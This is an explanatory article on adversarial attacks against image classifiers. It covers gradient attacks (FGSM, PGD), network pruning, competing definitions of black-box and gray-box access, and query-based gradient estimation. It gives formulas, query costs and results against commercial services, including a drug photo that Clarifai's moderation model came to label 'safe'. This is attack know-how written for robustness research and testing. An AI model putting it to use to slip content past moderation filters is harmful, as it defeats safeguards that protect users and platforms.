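# What counts as a black-box adversarial attack: queries, surrogate models and the testing of pruned networks

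## What is an adversarial attack, and what is a pruned network?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which the researchers shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, causing the network GoogLeNet to label it "gibbon". The altered picture, called an adversarial example, looks the same as the original to a human eye. Attacks on learned classifiers are older than this work on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers tricked linear spam filters with a few changes to the text of an email.

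Network pruning removes part of a trained neural network so that the remainder needs less memory and energy and fits on a phone or a camera. Researchers combine the two subjects when they study how well a pruned network withstands adversarial attacks.

### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

A classifier receives an input x and returns K scores, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. For an image, x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of these numbers. The notation f(x; θ) shows that the scores depend on both the input x and the network's parameters θ, which are the weights set by training.

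The softmax function turns the raw scores (the logits, z) into confidences that are positive and sum to one: the confidence in class i is p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j), with the sum running over all classes. A loss function then measures how badly the network does on an input whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y

This loss is 0.01 when the model's confidence in the true class is 0.99, and 4.6 when that confidence is 0.01. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ to lower the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. The attacker uses its signs to choose which values to raise and which to lower to make the prediction worse.

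### The attack problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1.

The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ bound of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight brightness levels. Changing every value by the full eight levels gives an L2 length of about 1.74. An L2 bound of 1.74 allows that perturbation, but it also allows the attacker to change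 three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which the L∞ bound forbids. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the norm and ε are reported with it.

Some attacks instead search for the smallest δ that changes the prediction. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, call these minimum-norm attacks, and call attacks with a fixed budget maximum-confidence attacks. Biggio and Roli accept the smallest perturbation as a measure of a model's sensitivity, but think it represents an attacker's behavior poorly. An attacker who may change the image by up to ε has good reason to use the full budget to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

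An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t beforehand and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t), the loss for that class. Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", because in earlier security work a targeted attack meant one aimed at a particular user or sample, whatever the resulting error.

### One step or many

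The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues solves the L∞ problem approximately in a single step. Close to x the loss is nearly linear, so a perturbation δ raises it by about the sum, over all input values, of the gradient at that value times the change to it. Each change may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, independently of the others. The sum is therefore greatest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

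x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The same reasoning explains why changes too small to see can have large effects. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, this perturbation shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. For logistic regression, which is linear up to its last step, FGSM gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 to raise such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% in distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s.

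The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version of the attack, in which the plus sign becomes a minus and the chosen class t replaces y. The attacker now changes the input to lower the loss for t.

A deep network is only roughly linear, and its gradient changes along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly describes FGSM as a method built for speed, with no claim to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

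xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which returns the image to the nearest permitted point if a step has taken it outside the budget. Under an L∞ bound, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original. Under an L2 bound, the attacker shrinks δ until its length is ε, and the steps follow the gradient itself rather than its signs. PGD often begins from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though they did not rule out rare points with much higher loss.

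FGSM and PGD both need the model's parameters because they compute the input gradient by backpropagation. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, layer by layer. Where a layer multiplied its input by a weight matrix W, backpropagation multiplies by the transpose of W, so it can't continue without W. Somebody who can only submit images and read the confidences sees the value of the loss for those images but not its gradient. FGSM uses one backward pass, and PGD uses one for every step. The attack is a white-box attack when the θ in the formula belongs to the model under attack, called the target model. But θ can also belong to a different network, because an attacker can compute the gradients on one network and show the finished image to another.

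### What an accuracy under attack measures

Researchers usually report the result as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Among the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, the attack success rate is the share that it misclassifies afterwards.

Both figures depend on the attack as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it resist attack, then attacked it in several ways with the same L∞ budget of eight brightness levels. The success rates below are calculated from their accuracies, assuming that no misclassified image became correctly classified under attack.

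| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | – |
| FGSM | the target itself | 56.1% | 36% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself | 50.0% | 43% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself | 45.8% | 48% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% | 26% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on ordinary images only | 86.0% | 1% |

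The target has the same weights in every row. It looks almost immune in the last row, but PGD with 20 steps succeeds on more than half of all test images. The adversarial examples that PGD finds still exist in the last row, but the weaker attack misses most of them because the two networks' gradients match poorly. Robust accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack within the same budget can lower.

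A model's gradients can also mislead an attacker when they come from the target itself. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant keeps the highest score highest, so the predictions and adversarial examples stay the same. However, the confidences move so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model whose input gradients were almost all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. This condition, in which the gradients become useless to the attacker but the adversarial examples remain, is called gradient masking.

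Such cases were common. Croce and Hein combined four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, into a standard test called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported. In 2024, Piras and colleagues still treated AutoAttack as the reference method and considered evaluations with a single attack often unreliable.

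### How pruning works

Pruning starts from a trained network f(x; θ), the original network, and produces

f(x; M ⊙ θ)

where M is a mask, a list of zeros and ones as long as θ, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. With θ = (0.8, −0.05, −0.6, 0.1) and M = (1, 0, 1, 0), the pruned network has the weights (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0).

Choosing M is difficult. The ideal mask would keep a given number of weights at the lowest loss, but, as Piras and colleagues explain, finding it is a combinatorial problem that ordinary training methods cannot solve directly. In practice, engineers give each weight a score and delete the lowest-scoring ones. Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value |θ| as the score. In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) set the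 cut-off by the desired compression. To make a network four times smaller, they delete every weight whose score falls below the 75th percentile, either layer by layer or across the whole network. The rule is crude but works well, partly because, as the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes, trained weights usually cluster around zero.

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million in this way without losing accuracy.

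Deleting individual weights leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, and standard hardware and software gain little speed from them. Filter pruning instead removes whole filters, the blocks of weights in a convolutional layer that each produce one channel of its output, called a feature map. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) add up the absolute weights of each filter and delete the filters with the smallest sums, along with their feature maps and the parts of the next layer that read those maps. They then copy the remaining weights into a new, smaller network without scattered zeros. Applied to VGG-16, a larger classifier, on CIFAR-10, this method removed 64% of the parameters and 34% of the arithmetic. The error rate was 6.75% before pruning and 6.60% after pruning and retraining.

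Retraining after the cut, known as fine-tuning, let Han and colleagues reduce a network to about a tenth of its connections before accuracy began to fall, compared with about a third without retraining. They started retraining from the surviving weights because fresh random values gave worse results. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found that starting from the surviving weights was the most common choice, though some methods rewind the weights to an earlier stage of training or start them afresh.

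Fine-tuning also complicates the formula. The resulting network is f(x; M ⊙ θ′), with new values θ′ where the mask has ones, which is why Blalock and colleagues write their definition in this form. The pruned network takes its structure and starting values from the original, but how far θ′ ends up from θ depends on the training recipe. Han and colleagues retrained AlexNet at a hundredth of its initial learning rate, which suggests small adjustments, but they did so for 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

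### Small devices and what their attackers know

The main reason to prune networks for small devices is that reading from memory uses a lot of energy. In the chip technology that Han and colleagues considered, fetching a 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, while adding two such numbers takes about one. A network with a billion connections that runs 20 times a second would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far more than a phone can supply. A pruned network has fewer weights to fetch and may even fit in the chip's own memory, which uses less energy. Its smaller file is also easier to store and to distribute with an app.

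*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) describes firms that take a publicly available model, compress it and build it into a product. An attacker can download the public model and so knows θ, but has no access to the mask M or the fine-tuned weights θ′ inside the device. The attacker can run FGSM or PGD on the original network and then show the resulting images to the pruned one. The attack uses no gradients from the target, but the attacker has the weights from which the target was made, which is much more than an outsider would have.

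Researchers use the term "black-box" only for attacks made without access to the target's internals, but the case just described shows that this definition is vague. Biggio and Roli list what an attacker may know about a system: its training data, the features it uses, its learning algorithm and its trained parameters. The list does not include the weights of a closely related model, so it does not settle what an attacker must lack for a test to count as black-box.

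## What does black-box access allow an attacker to see?

An attacker with black-box access to a target model sees at most its outputs, never its parameters or gradients. In a query, the attacker sends the model an image and reads the output, and may then send another. What a query reveals depends on how much of the output the model's owner chooses to return.

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) shows a classifier's confidence scores for a photograph of a cat before and after an attack. Before the attack, the classifier gave "tabby" 0.706, "tiger cat" 0.221 and "Egyptian cat" 0.046, with much lower scores for "window screen" and "Persian cat". After the attack, the top label was "shower curtain" at 0.236, and "tabby" had fallen to 0.157.

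If the model returns only a label, the attacker sees no change until the label switches from "tabby" to "shower curtain". Every earlier attempt returns "tabby", however close it came. If the model also returns confidences, the attacker can use them to compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, and watch it rise from 0.35 to 1.85, which shows progress before the label changes. Some services return only the few highest confidences. "Shower curtain" was not among the top five for the original photograph, so an attacker aiming for that class would see no sign of progress until it entered the list.

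Sources disagree about whether a black-box attacker can see the logits. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) gives the attacker only the probabilities, not the logits or gradients. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows access to confidence scores or logits. The choice makes little practical difference, because the log of a class's probability, log p_i, equals its logit z_i minus an amount that is the same for every class. An attacker who sees all the probabilities therefore knows the logits up to an additive constant, unless the service rounds its answers.

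### Must a black-box attacker query the target?

The definition limits what the attacker can see but does not specify whether the attacker has to look at anything. Researchers have answered this question differently.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) described the black-box setting in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* as one "where the attacker only has query access to the model". They considered the usual version too generous because it lets the attacker read the full output for any number of inputs, so they defined three narrower settings, in which the attacker has a limited number of queries, sees only part of the output, or sees only the label. The documentation of HEART, a software library for testing models against attacks, describes black-box access similarly. In its *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, the attacker "does not have any information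 or access to the model" beyond submitting inputs and observing outputs, and the main measure of a black-box attack is the number of queries it needs.

If "black-box" means that the attacker can query the target, an attack without queries needs another name. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) uses "blind" for an attacker who has some labelled data like the target's but no access to the target. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, use "no-box" for an attacker who makes no queries and has neither the parameters nor the training set. Their attacker has at most 20 images from the same field, trains an auto-encoder (a network that learns to produce an image from an image) on them, and uses it to make the adversarial examples.

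Li, Guo and Chen tried this on a commercial service that recognises celebrities. Using ten face images for each adversarial example, they cut the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.4%. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.1 or about 25 brightness levels, three times the common limit on CIFAR-10. Still, the result makes the query-only definition look odd, because that definition doesn't count the attack as black-box even though this attacker has less access than any attacker who queries the target.

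The meaning of "no-box" also varies. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the no-box attacker knows the target's model family, has a dataset similar to the target's training data and can train a classifier from that family. Like an attacker with 20 images, this one makes no queries, but it has far more to work with.

Other researchers count attacks through a surrogate as black-box whether or not the attacker queries the target. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists such an attack in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, the attacker has full access to one or more proxy models that are "representative of the target model", runs a white-box attack on them and relies on the result also working on the target. Queries are optional, though an attacker who can reach the target may use them to check that the attack works. *RobustBlack* (Djilani,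 Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also counts attacks that use transfer, queries or both as black-box. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) divides black-box attackers into "adaptive" ones, who query the target, and "non-adaptive" ones, who know only the distribution of its training data and attack a local model instead.

NIST's taxonomy supports both meanings of "black-box attack". Its overview of evasion attacks describes black-box attackers as having query access, then lists transfer among their methods. Its detailed section on black-box evasion covers only attacks that query the target, and transfer has a separate section.

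### When do researchers call a surrogate attack gray-box?

Biggio and Roli put most surrogate attacks in a middle category. They write what an attacker may know as (D, X, f, w), for data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters. A hat over a symbol marks anything the attacker has to approximate.

| Setting in Biggio and Roli | Attacker's knowledge | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (D, X, f, w) | white-box |
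| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | gray-box |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | gray-box |
| Zero knowledge | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | black-box |

With a surrogate learner, the attacker collects data from a similar source, picks a type of model and trains it. This is an ordinary transfer attack, which Biggio and Roli call gray-box. Its notation differs from that of zero knowledge only in the hat on X. They also explain that even a zero-knowledge attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals, and anyone who attacks an image network knows that its input features, X, are pixels. The hat on X is therefore unnecessary for image classifiers, and without it the last two rows of the table are the same. Queries do not separate them either, because Biggio and Roli allow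 the gray-box attacker to get labels from the target too. So for image classifiers, their scheme does not clearly distinguish a gray-box surrogate attack from a black-box one.

Co and colleagues distinguish grey-box from black-box attacks by the attacker's data. Their grey-box attacker has training data similar to the target's and can build a surrogate of similar scale, which they describe as the usual setting for transfer attacks. Their black-box attacker has no such data and can only query the target. In a method by Papernot and colleagues, the attacker makes synthetic images, gets the target to classify them and trains a substitute on the answers. Co and colleagues treat this as a transfer attack adapted to the black-box setting, since the attacker no longer needs labelled training data. Under their definition, an attack that uses a surrogate can still be black-box, but this may depend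 on how the attacker obtained the surrogate.

The name gray-box also covers attackers who know nearly everything. In the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a gray-box attacker may know the architecture, the parameters and the training data, and lack only knowledge of the defence. One of NIST's examples of a gray-box attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. FGSM and PGD don't use the training data, so this attacker can run both on the target exactly as a white-box attacker would. NIST requires knowledge of only the architecture and parameters in its own section on white-box evasion, so the same attacker counts as white-box there. White-box is the better name, because the attack uses the target's own gradients.

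Such disagreements have led to calls for clearer reporting. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticises the inconsistent use of "black box" and asks researchers to state exactly how much access they allow. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) makes the same request for gray-box attacks. *Divided We Fall* (2025) still defines a gray-box attacker only as one with more knowledge than a black-box attacker and less than a white-box one.

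### The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) put these calls into practice. They surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers, all of which they count as black-box, and recorded separately what each attacker could do and what they had. Their taxonomy has four axes.

Every attacker submits a final adversarial input, but only some can query the target interactively beforehand. Someone writing malware for a stranger's computer, for instance, may be unable to test it on the victim's detector first. Where queries are possible, the owner may limit their rate or charge for them, and the attacker may want to avoid suspicion. An attacker who owns the device on which the model runs can query it without limit, but still has no access to the weights if the model is encrypted inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor.

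In response to a query, the target model may return only the predicted label, the confidence scores of the k highest classes, or the scores of all classes. Suya and colleagues found that, within 10,000 queries, the best attack using only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks using all the scores succeeded almost always. They consider top-k scores the most likely setting for real services, but found only one attack designed for it, by Ilyas and colleagues.

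**Quality of auxiliary data.** Auxiliary data are the examples the attacker has at the start. Suya and colleagues classify these data by whether their distribution overlaps completely, partly or not at all with that of the target's training data. An attacker with different photographs from the same source has complete overlap, because the individual files don't need to match.

The paper classes attackers by whether they have enough auxiliary data to train a useful model. It sets no fixed threshold, but one option it suggests is enough data to train a surrogate whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the target's.

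Pretrained models complicate the two data axes because an attacker who downloads a trained classifier may have no data but still benefits from the data used to train it. Suya and colleagues therefore treat pretrained models as a sub-axis. They count the attacker's own data as zero and judge the quality by the data someone else used to train the model.

Black-box attackers can have very different resources, as four well-known attacks show. The Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and checks the scores, while the Boundary Attack takes random steps along the border between two labels. Papernot and colleagues developed substitute training. The momentum attack is a transfer attack that smooths the surrogate's gradients across steps.

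| Attack | Interactive queries | Feedback | Quality of auxiliary data | Quantity of auxiliary data | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | yes | all confidences | not applicable | none | no |
| Boundary Attack | yes | label only | not applicable | none | no |
| Substitute training | yes | label only | complete overlap | too little to train a useful model | no |
| Momentum attack | no | none | complete overlap, through the surrogate | none | yes |

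These entries are open to dispute. Suya and colleagues classify substitute training as an attack that uses only labels, while NIST describes the queries in substitute training as score-based.

Separate records also make comparisons fairer. An attack called ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than the older Square Attack, but much of this apparent advantage came from its surrogate models, which the Square Attack didn't have. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried to transfer adversarial examples from the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack on the images where transfer had failed. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF.

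The axes give 24 combinations of access and data, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. Nobody had studied attackers who have plenty of data but whose data overlap only partly, or not at all, with the target's training data. Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most realistic situation. An attacker can easily collect images from the internet but would struggle to get a company's private training data.

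The taxonomy has a more serious gap for pruned networks. It classifies a pretrained surrogate by its training data, but not by whether the surrogate shares weights with the target. Suppose an engineer prunes a CIFAR-10 network, and an attacker can build adversarial examples on either the original network or an unrelated network trained on the same images. The taxonomy classifies both attacks the same way on every axis, even though only the original network supplied the pruned network's structure and starting weights.

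### Why weights differ from architecture and data

Attackers can know different amounts about a target's architecture. An attacker may know only that the target is a neural network, or that it is a convolutional network, or may know the exact number and size of its layers. Each detail helps the attacker choose a surrogate, and Suya and colleagues note that identifying even the family of models can improve an attack. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrong can still attack the target, but less effectively.

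More or better training data can also bring an attacker's surrogate closer to the target, but it never gives the attacker the target's own gradients. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) limits the no-box attacker to a small number of samples because an attacker with about as many samples as the target's developers had could train a surrogate similar to the target, "making the condition of inaccessible training data meaningless". Keeping the original data secret therefore offers little protection if equivalent data is easy to find.

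An attacker who has the target's weights and architecture can compute its gradients exactly by backpropagation. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues gives an idea of how much this helps. Even an attacker who lacks the weights of their robust network can know its architecture, data and training method, and use them to train an independent copy. Seven-step PGD on such a copy left the target's robust accuracy 14 percentage points higher than the same attack using the target's own gradients.

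An attacker may have some of the target's weights, for example if a company takes all but the last layer of its product from a public model. The attacker still cannot compute the gradient exactly, because backpropagation has to pass through the missing layer. Replacing that layer with a guess or training a new one produces a surrogate, which can be very good. Surrogates vary in how closely they match the target, but even a close one does not give the attacker the target's full set of weights.

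A surrogate model's closeness to its target does not alone show what access the attacker had. An attacker can copy a model by sending it many queries and training a new network on its outputs. Suya and colleagues cite one such method, DisGUIDE, that uses at least four million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10. Another attacker might get an equally close copy from a former employee of the developer. The two copies could produce equally effective adversarial examples, but only the first attacker was limited to the target's outputs.

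### A two-part test

Since the names are unreliable, it is more useful to ask two questions about any attack:

1. What did the attack receive from the target?
2. Where did the model that supplied the gradients come from?

An attacker may see nothing from the target model, only its predicted labels, some or all of its confidence scores, or its parameters and gradients. Access to parameters and gradients makes the attack white-box. The other cases are all black-box, but papers should also report the type of output and the number of queries, because both strongly affect the results.

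The limits of black-box access apply to the attack. In most robustness tests the researcher has the target's weights on the same computer, which does no harm as long as the attack never uses them. But information from the target can still influence the attack without the researcher noticing. Suya and colleagues ran a transfer attack against a robustly trained network and found that the attack's success peaked at around ten steps, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end. An attacker who saw only the surrogates would have had no reason to stop at ten. A researcher who tries several step counts on the target and reports the best one has used the target's answers, even if the method section describes an attack without queries.

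Attacks also differ in where their gradients come from. The Square Attack and the Boundary Attack use no surrogate and need no gradients. In other attacks, the attacker takes gradients from a surrogate trained on separate data, a surrogate trained on the target's answers, or a downloaded model that somebody else trained independently. None of these gives the attacker weights from the target's development. The surrogate may also be an earlier version of the target, or another model that shares weights with it. An attacker with such a model has partial knowledge of the target's internals, even if the attacker has received no output from the target.

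To judge an attacker's access, we need to know both what the target returned and which surrogate the attacker used. The target's responses alone don't distinguish an attack built on a leaked earlier version of the target from one built on 20 photographs from the internet. Knowing only the surrogate is also insufficient, because two attackers can download the same model while one makes no queries and the other sends the target a million images.

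The test classifies the disputed cases more clearly than their names do. Li, Guo and Chen reject the term "black-box" for their attack, but it stays well within black-box access because it receives nothing from the target and takes its gradients from a network trained on a handful of the attacker's own images. NIST's gray-box attacker has white-box access if they know the model's parameters. MITRE's description of "Black-Box Transfer" is not specific enough to classify, because it makes queries optional and lets the attacker obtain the proxy model in more than one way.

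In the case from Zhao and colleagues, the product returns nothing before it receives the final image, so the attack doesn't use the product's outputs. The attack instead takes its gradients from the public model that the firm compressed to make the product. That model's weights differ from the product's but are not independent of them, and the dispute over whether such a test is black-box is about how much that relationship matters.

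## How can an attack work from confidence scores alone?

An attacker who can read a target model's confidence scores knows the loss for any image they submit, but not its gradient. They can change the image slightly, query the target again and see how much the loss changes. Researchers call attacks that use this method score-based attacks.

In some score-based attacks, the attacker estimates the input gradient from how the confidence scores respond to many small changes to the input, then uses the estimate in FGSM or PGD. In others, the attacker tries random changes and keeps those that move the scores toward a misclassification, without estimating a gradient. Neither approach needs a surrogate model, so an attacker can use either on a pruned network without knowing anything about the original network.

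### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Two nearby values of a function are enough to estimate its slope. Let f be the attacker's loss, and let eᵢ be a list of zeros with a one in position i, so that x + h·eᵢ is the image with its ith value raised by h. The central difference formula estimates the slope for that value:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Suppose h is 0.0001, and the loss is 0.3502 after the attacker raises one input value by h and 0.3498 after they lower it by h. Dividing the difference of 0.0004 by 2h, or 0.0002, gives a slope of 2. The error shrinks with the square of h, but if h is too small, the rounding of the scores hides the difference.

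Each slope takes two queries to estimate, so a full gradient takes twice as many queries as the image has values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and needs 6,144 queries. A 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for larger classifiers, needs 301,056. One gradient is enough for a single FGSM step, but ten steps of PGD on the larger image would take about three million queries. The attacker can halve the number of queries by comparing each changed image with the unchanged one, but this makes the estimate less accurate.

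Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this formula. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means optimisation that uses a function's values but not its derivatives. Their attacker doesn't wait for a full gradient before changing the image. At each iteration, they pick 128 input values at random, estimate the slopes with 256 queries and update those 128 values at once. For an untargeted attack, the loss is

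f(x) = max( log p_y − log p_j , 0 )

where y is the true class and j is the wrong class with the highest confidence. The loss reaches zero when class j catches up with class y. Chen and colleagues take logarithms because a well-trained network often puts almost all its confidence in one class, which would otherwise hide changes in the rest. ZOO is a minimum-norm attack, so the attacker also tries to keep the L2 length of the perturbation small.

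Large images have too many values for this to work well, so Chen and colleagues search for a small noise pattern of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge it to cover the image. If the small pattern isn't enough, the attacker moves to finer ones and uses more queries on the regions that have changed most so far.

On a CIFAR-10 network, ZOO's untargeted attack always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation of 0.20. The white-box attack that ZOO is based on needed 0.18. Against Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images, with perturbations about three times as large as those of the white-box attack.

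The attacks needed a very large number of queries. Chen and colleagues stopped each untargeted attack on Inception v3 after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries. In a deliberately difficult targeted attack, they altered an image that the network recognised as a "bagel" with 97% confidence until the network classified it as a "grand piano". This attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that one commercial service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, after the first 2,500. At that rate, attacking one image with 384,000 queries would cost more than $900.

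### Estimating slopes for groups of pixels

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and it can work even when many of them are wrong. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of an image's values and a random sign for the rest. Random signs are right half the time, so about 60% of the signs were correct. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, a single step still made an ImageNet classifier misclassify more than 60% of images. An attacker can therefore use fewer queries by accepting a rough estimate of the gradient.

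In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) attack a network from its confidence scores alone by measuring several pixel values together. Their loss is the difference between the logit of the true class and the highest other logit, which can be computed from just the logarithms of the confidences.

The attacker divides the image's values at random into groups of eight. They raise all eight values in a group by a small amount δ and query the target, then lower all eight by δ from their original values and query again. Dividing the difference in loss by 2δ × 8 gives the average of the eight slopes, which the attacker uses for every value in the group. With this grouping, an estimate for a CIFAR-10 image takes 768 queries instead of 6,144.

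Some values will move in the wrong direction, but to a first approximation, moving the group as a whole can't make the attack worse. For example, if a group has two values with slopes of 3 and −1 and the attacker wants to raise the loss, the slopes sum to 2, so the attacker raises both values by ε and gains about 2ε. Moving each value in its own correct direction would have gained about 4ε.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network called ResNet-32, with an L∞ budget of eight brightness levels. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks.

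| Attack | Queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One step, each value measured separately | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 768 | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, each value measured separately | 61,440 | 100% |
| Ten steps, groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Ten rough steps work better than one careful step that uses a similar number of queries. The attacker draws new groups for each estimate, so a value that moved the wrong way in one step may move the right way in the next.

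Another way to save queries is to measure slopes along whole-image patterns. Bhagoji and colleagues found these patterns with principal component analysis, which identifies the ones that account for most of the variation in a set of images. With the 400 strongest patterns, each gradient estimate takes 800 queries. In ten-step targeted attacks, this method succeeded on 81.0% of images, compared with 97.0% for random groups of eight. It also requires the attacker to have images similar to the target's training data, which random grouping doesn't.

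They also attacked commercial models run by Clarifai. A model that detects explicit images misclassified 20 of 21 sampled images after about 200 queries each. Clarifai's content moderation model labelled a photograph of a drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries and a change of up to 16 brightness levels, it labelled the picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67.

All of these attacks need scores precise enough to show small differences. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the scores of undefended models to two decimal places, none of their gradient estimation attacks succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. For example, if the true confidences after the two test changes are 0.9991 and 0.9987, both round to 1.00 and the estimated slope is zero. However, Bhagoji and colleagues left the attacks' settings unchanged, and an attacker who knew about the rounding could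 try larger test changes.

### Estimating the gradient from random noise

Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimisation without derivatives. Their attacker changes every value of the image at once by adding random noise. Let each uᵢ be a noise pattern as large as the image, with every entry drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For a targeted attack towards class t, the estimated gradient is

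ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [ P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ

The sum runs over n noise patterns, σ sets the strength of the noise, and P(t | x) is the target model's confidence in class t for image x. Each pattern requires two queries, one with the pattern added to the image and one with it subtracted. The pattern's weight in the sum is positive if adding it gives the higher confidence in t, and negative if subtracting it does.

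On average, this sum points along the true gradient. For small σ, the bracket is close to 2σ times ∇P · uᵢ, the slope of P along the noise pattern, so the estimate is roughly the average of (∇P · uᵢ)uᵢ. Each component of this vector is the matching gradient component times the square of a noise entry, plus the other gradient components times products of two different noise entries. The squares average one and the products average zero, so the vector averages to the gradient.

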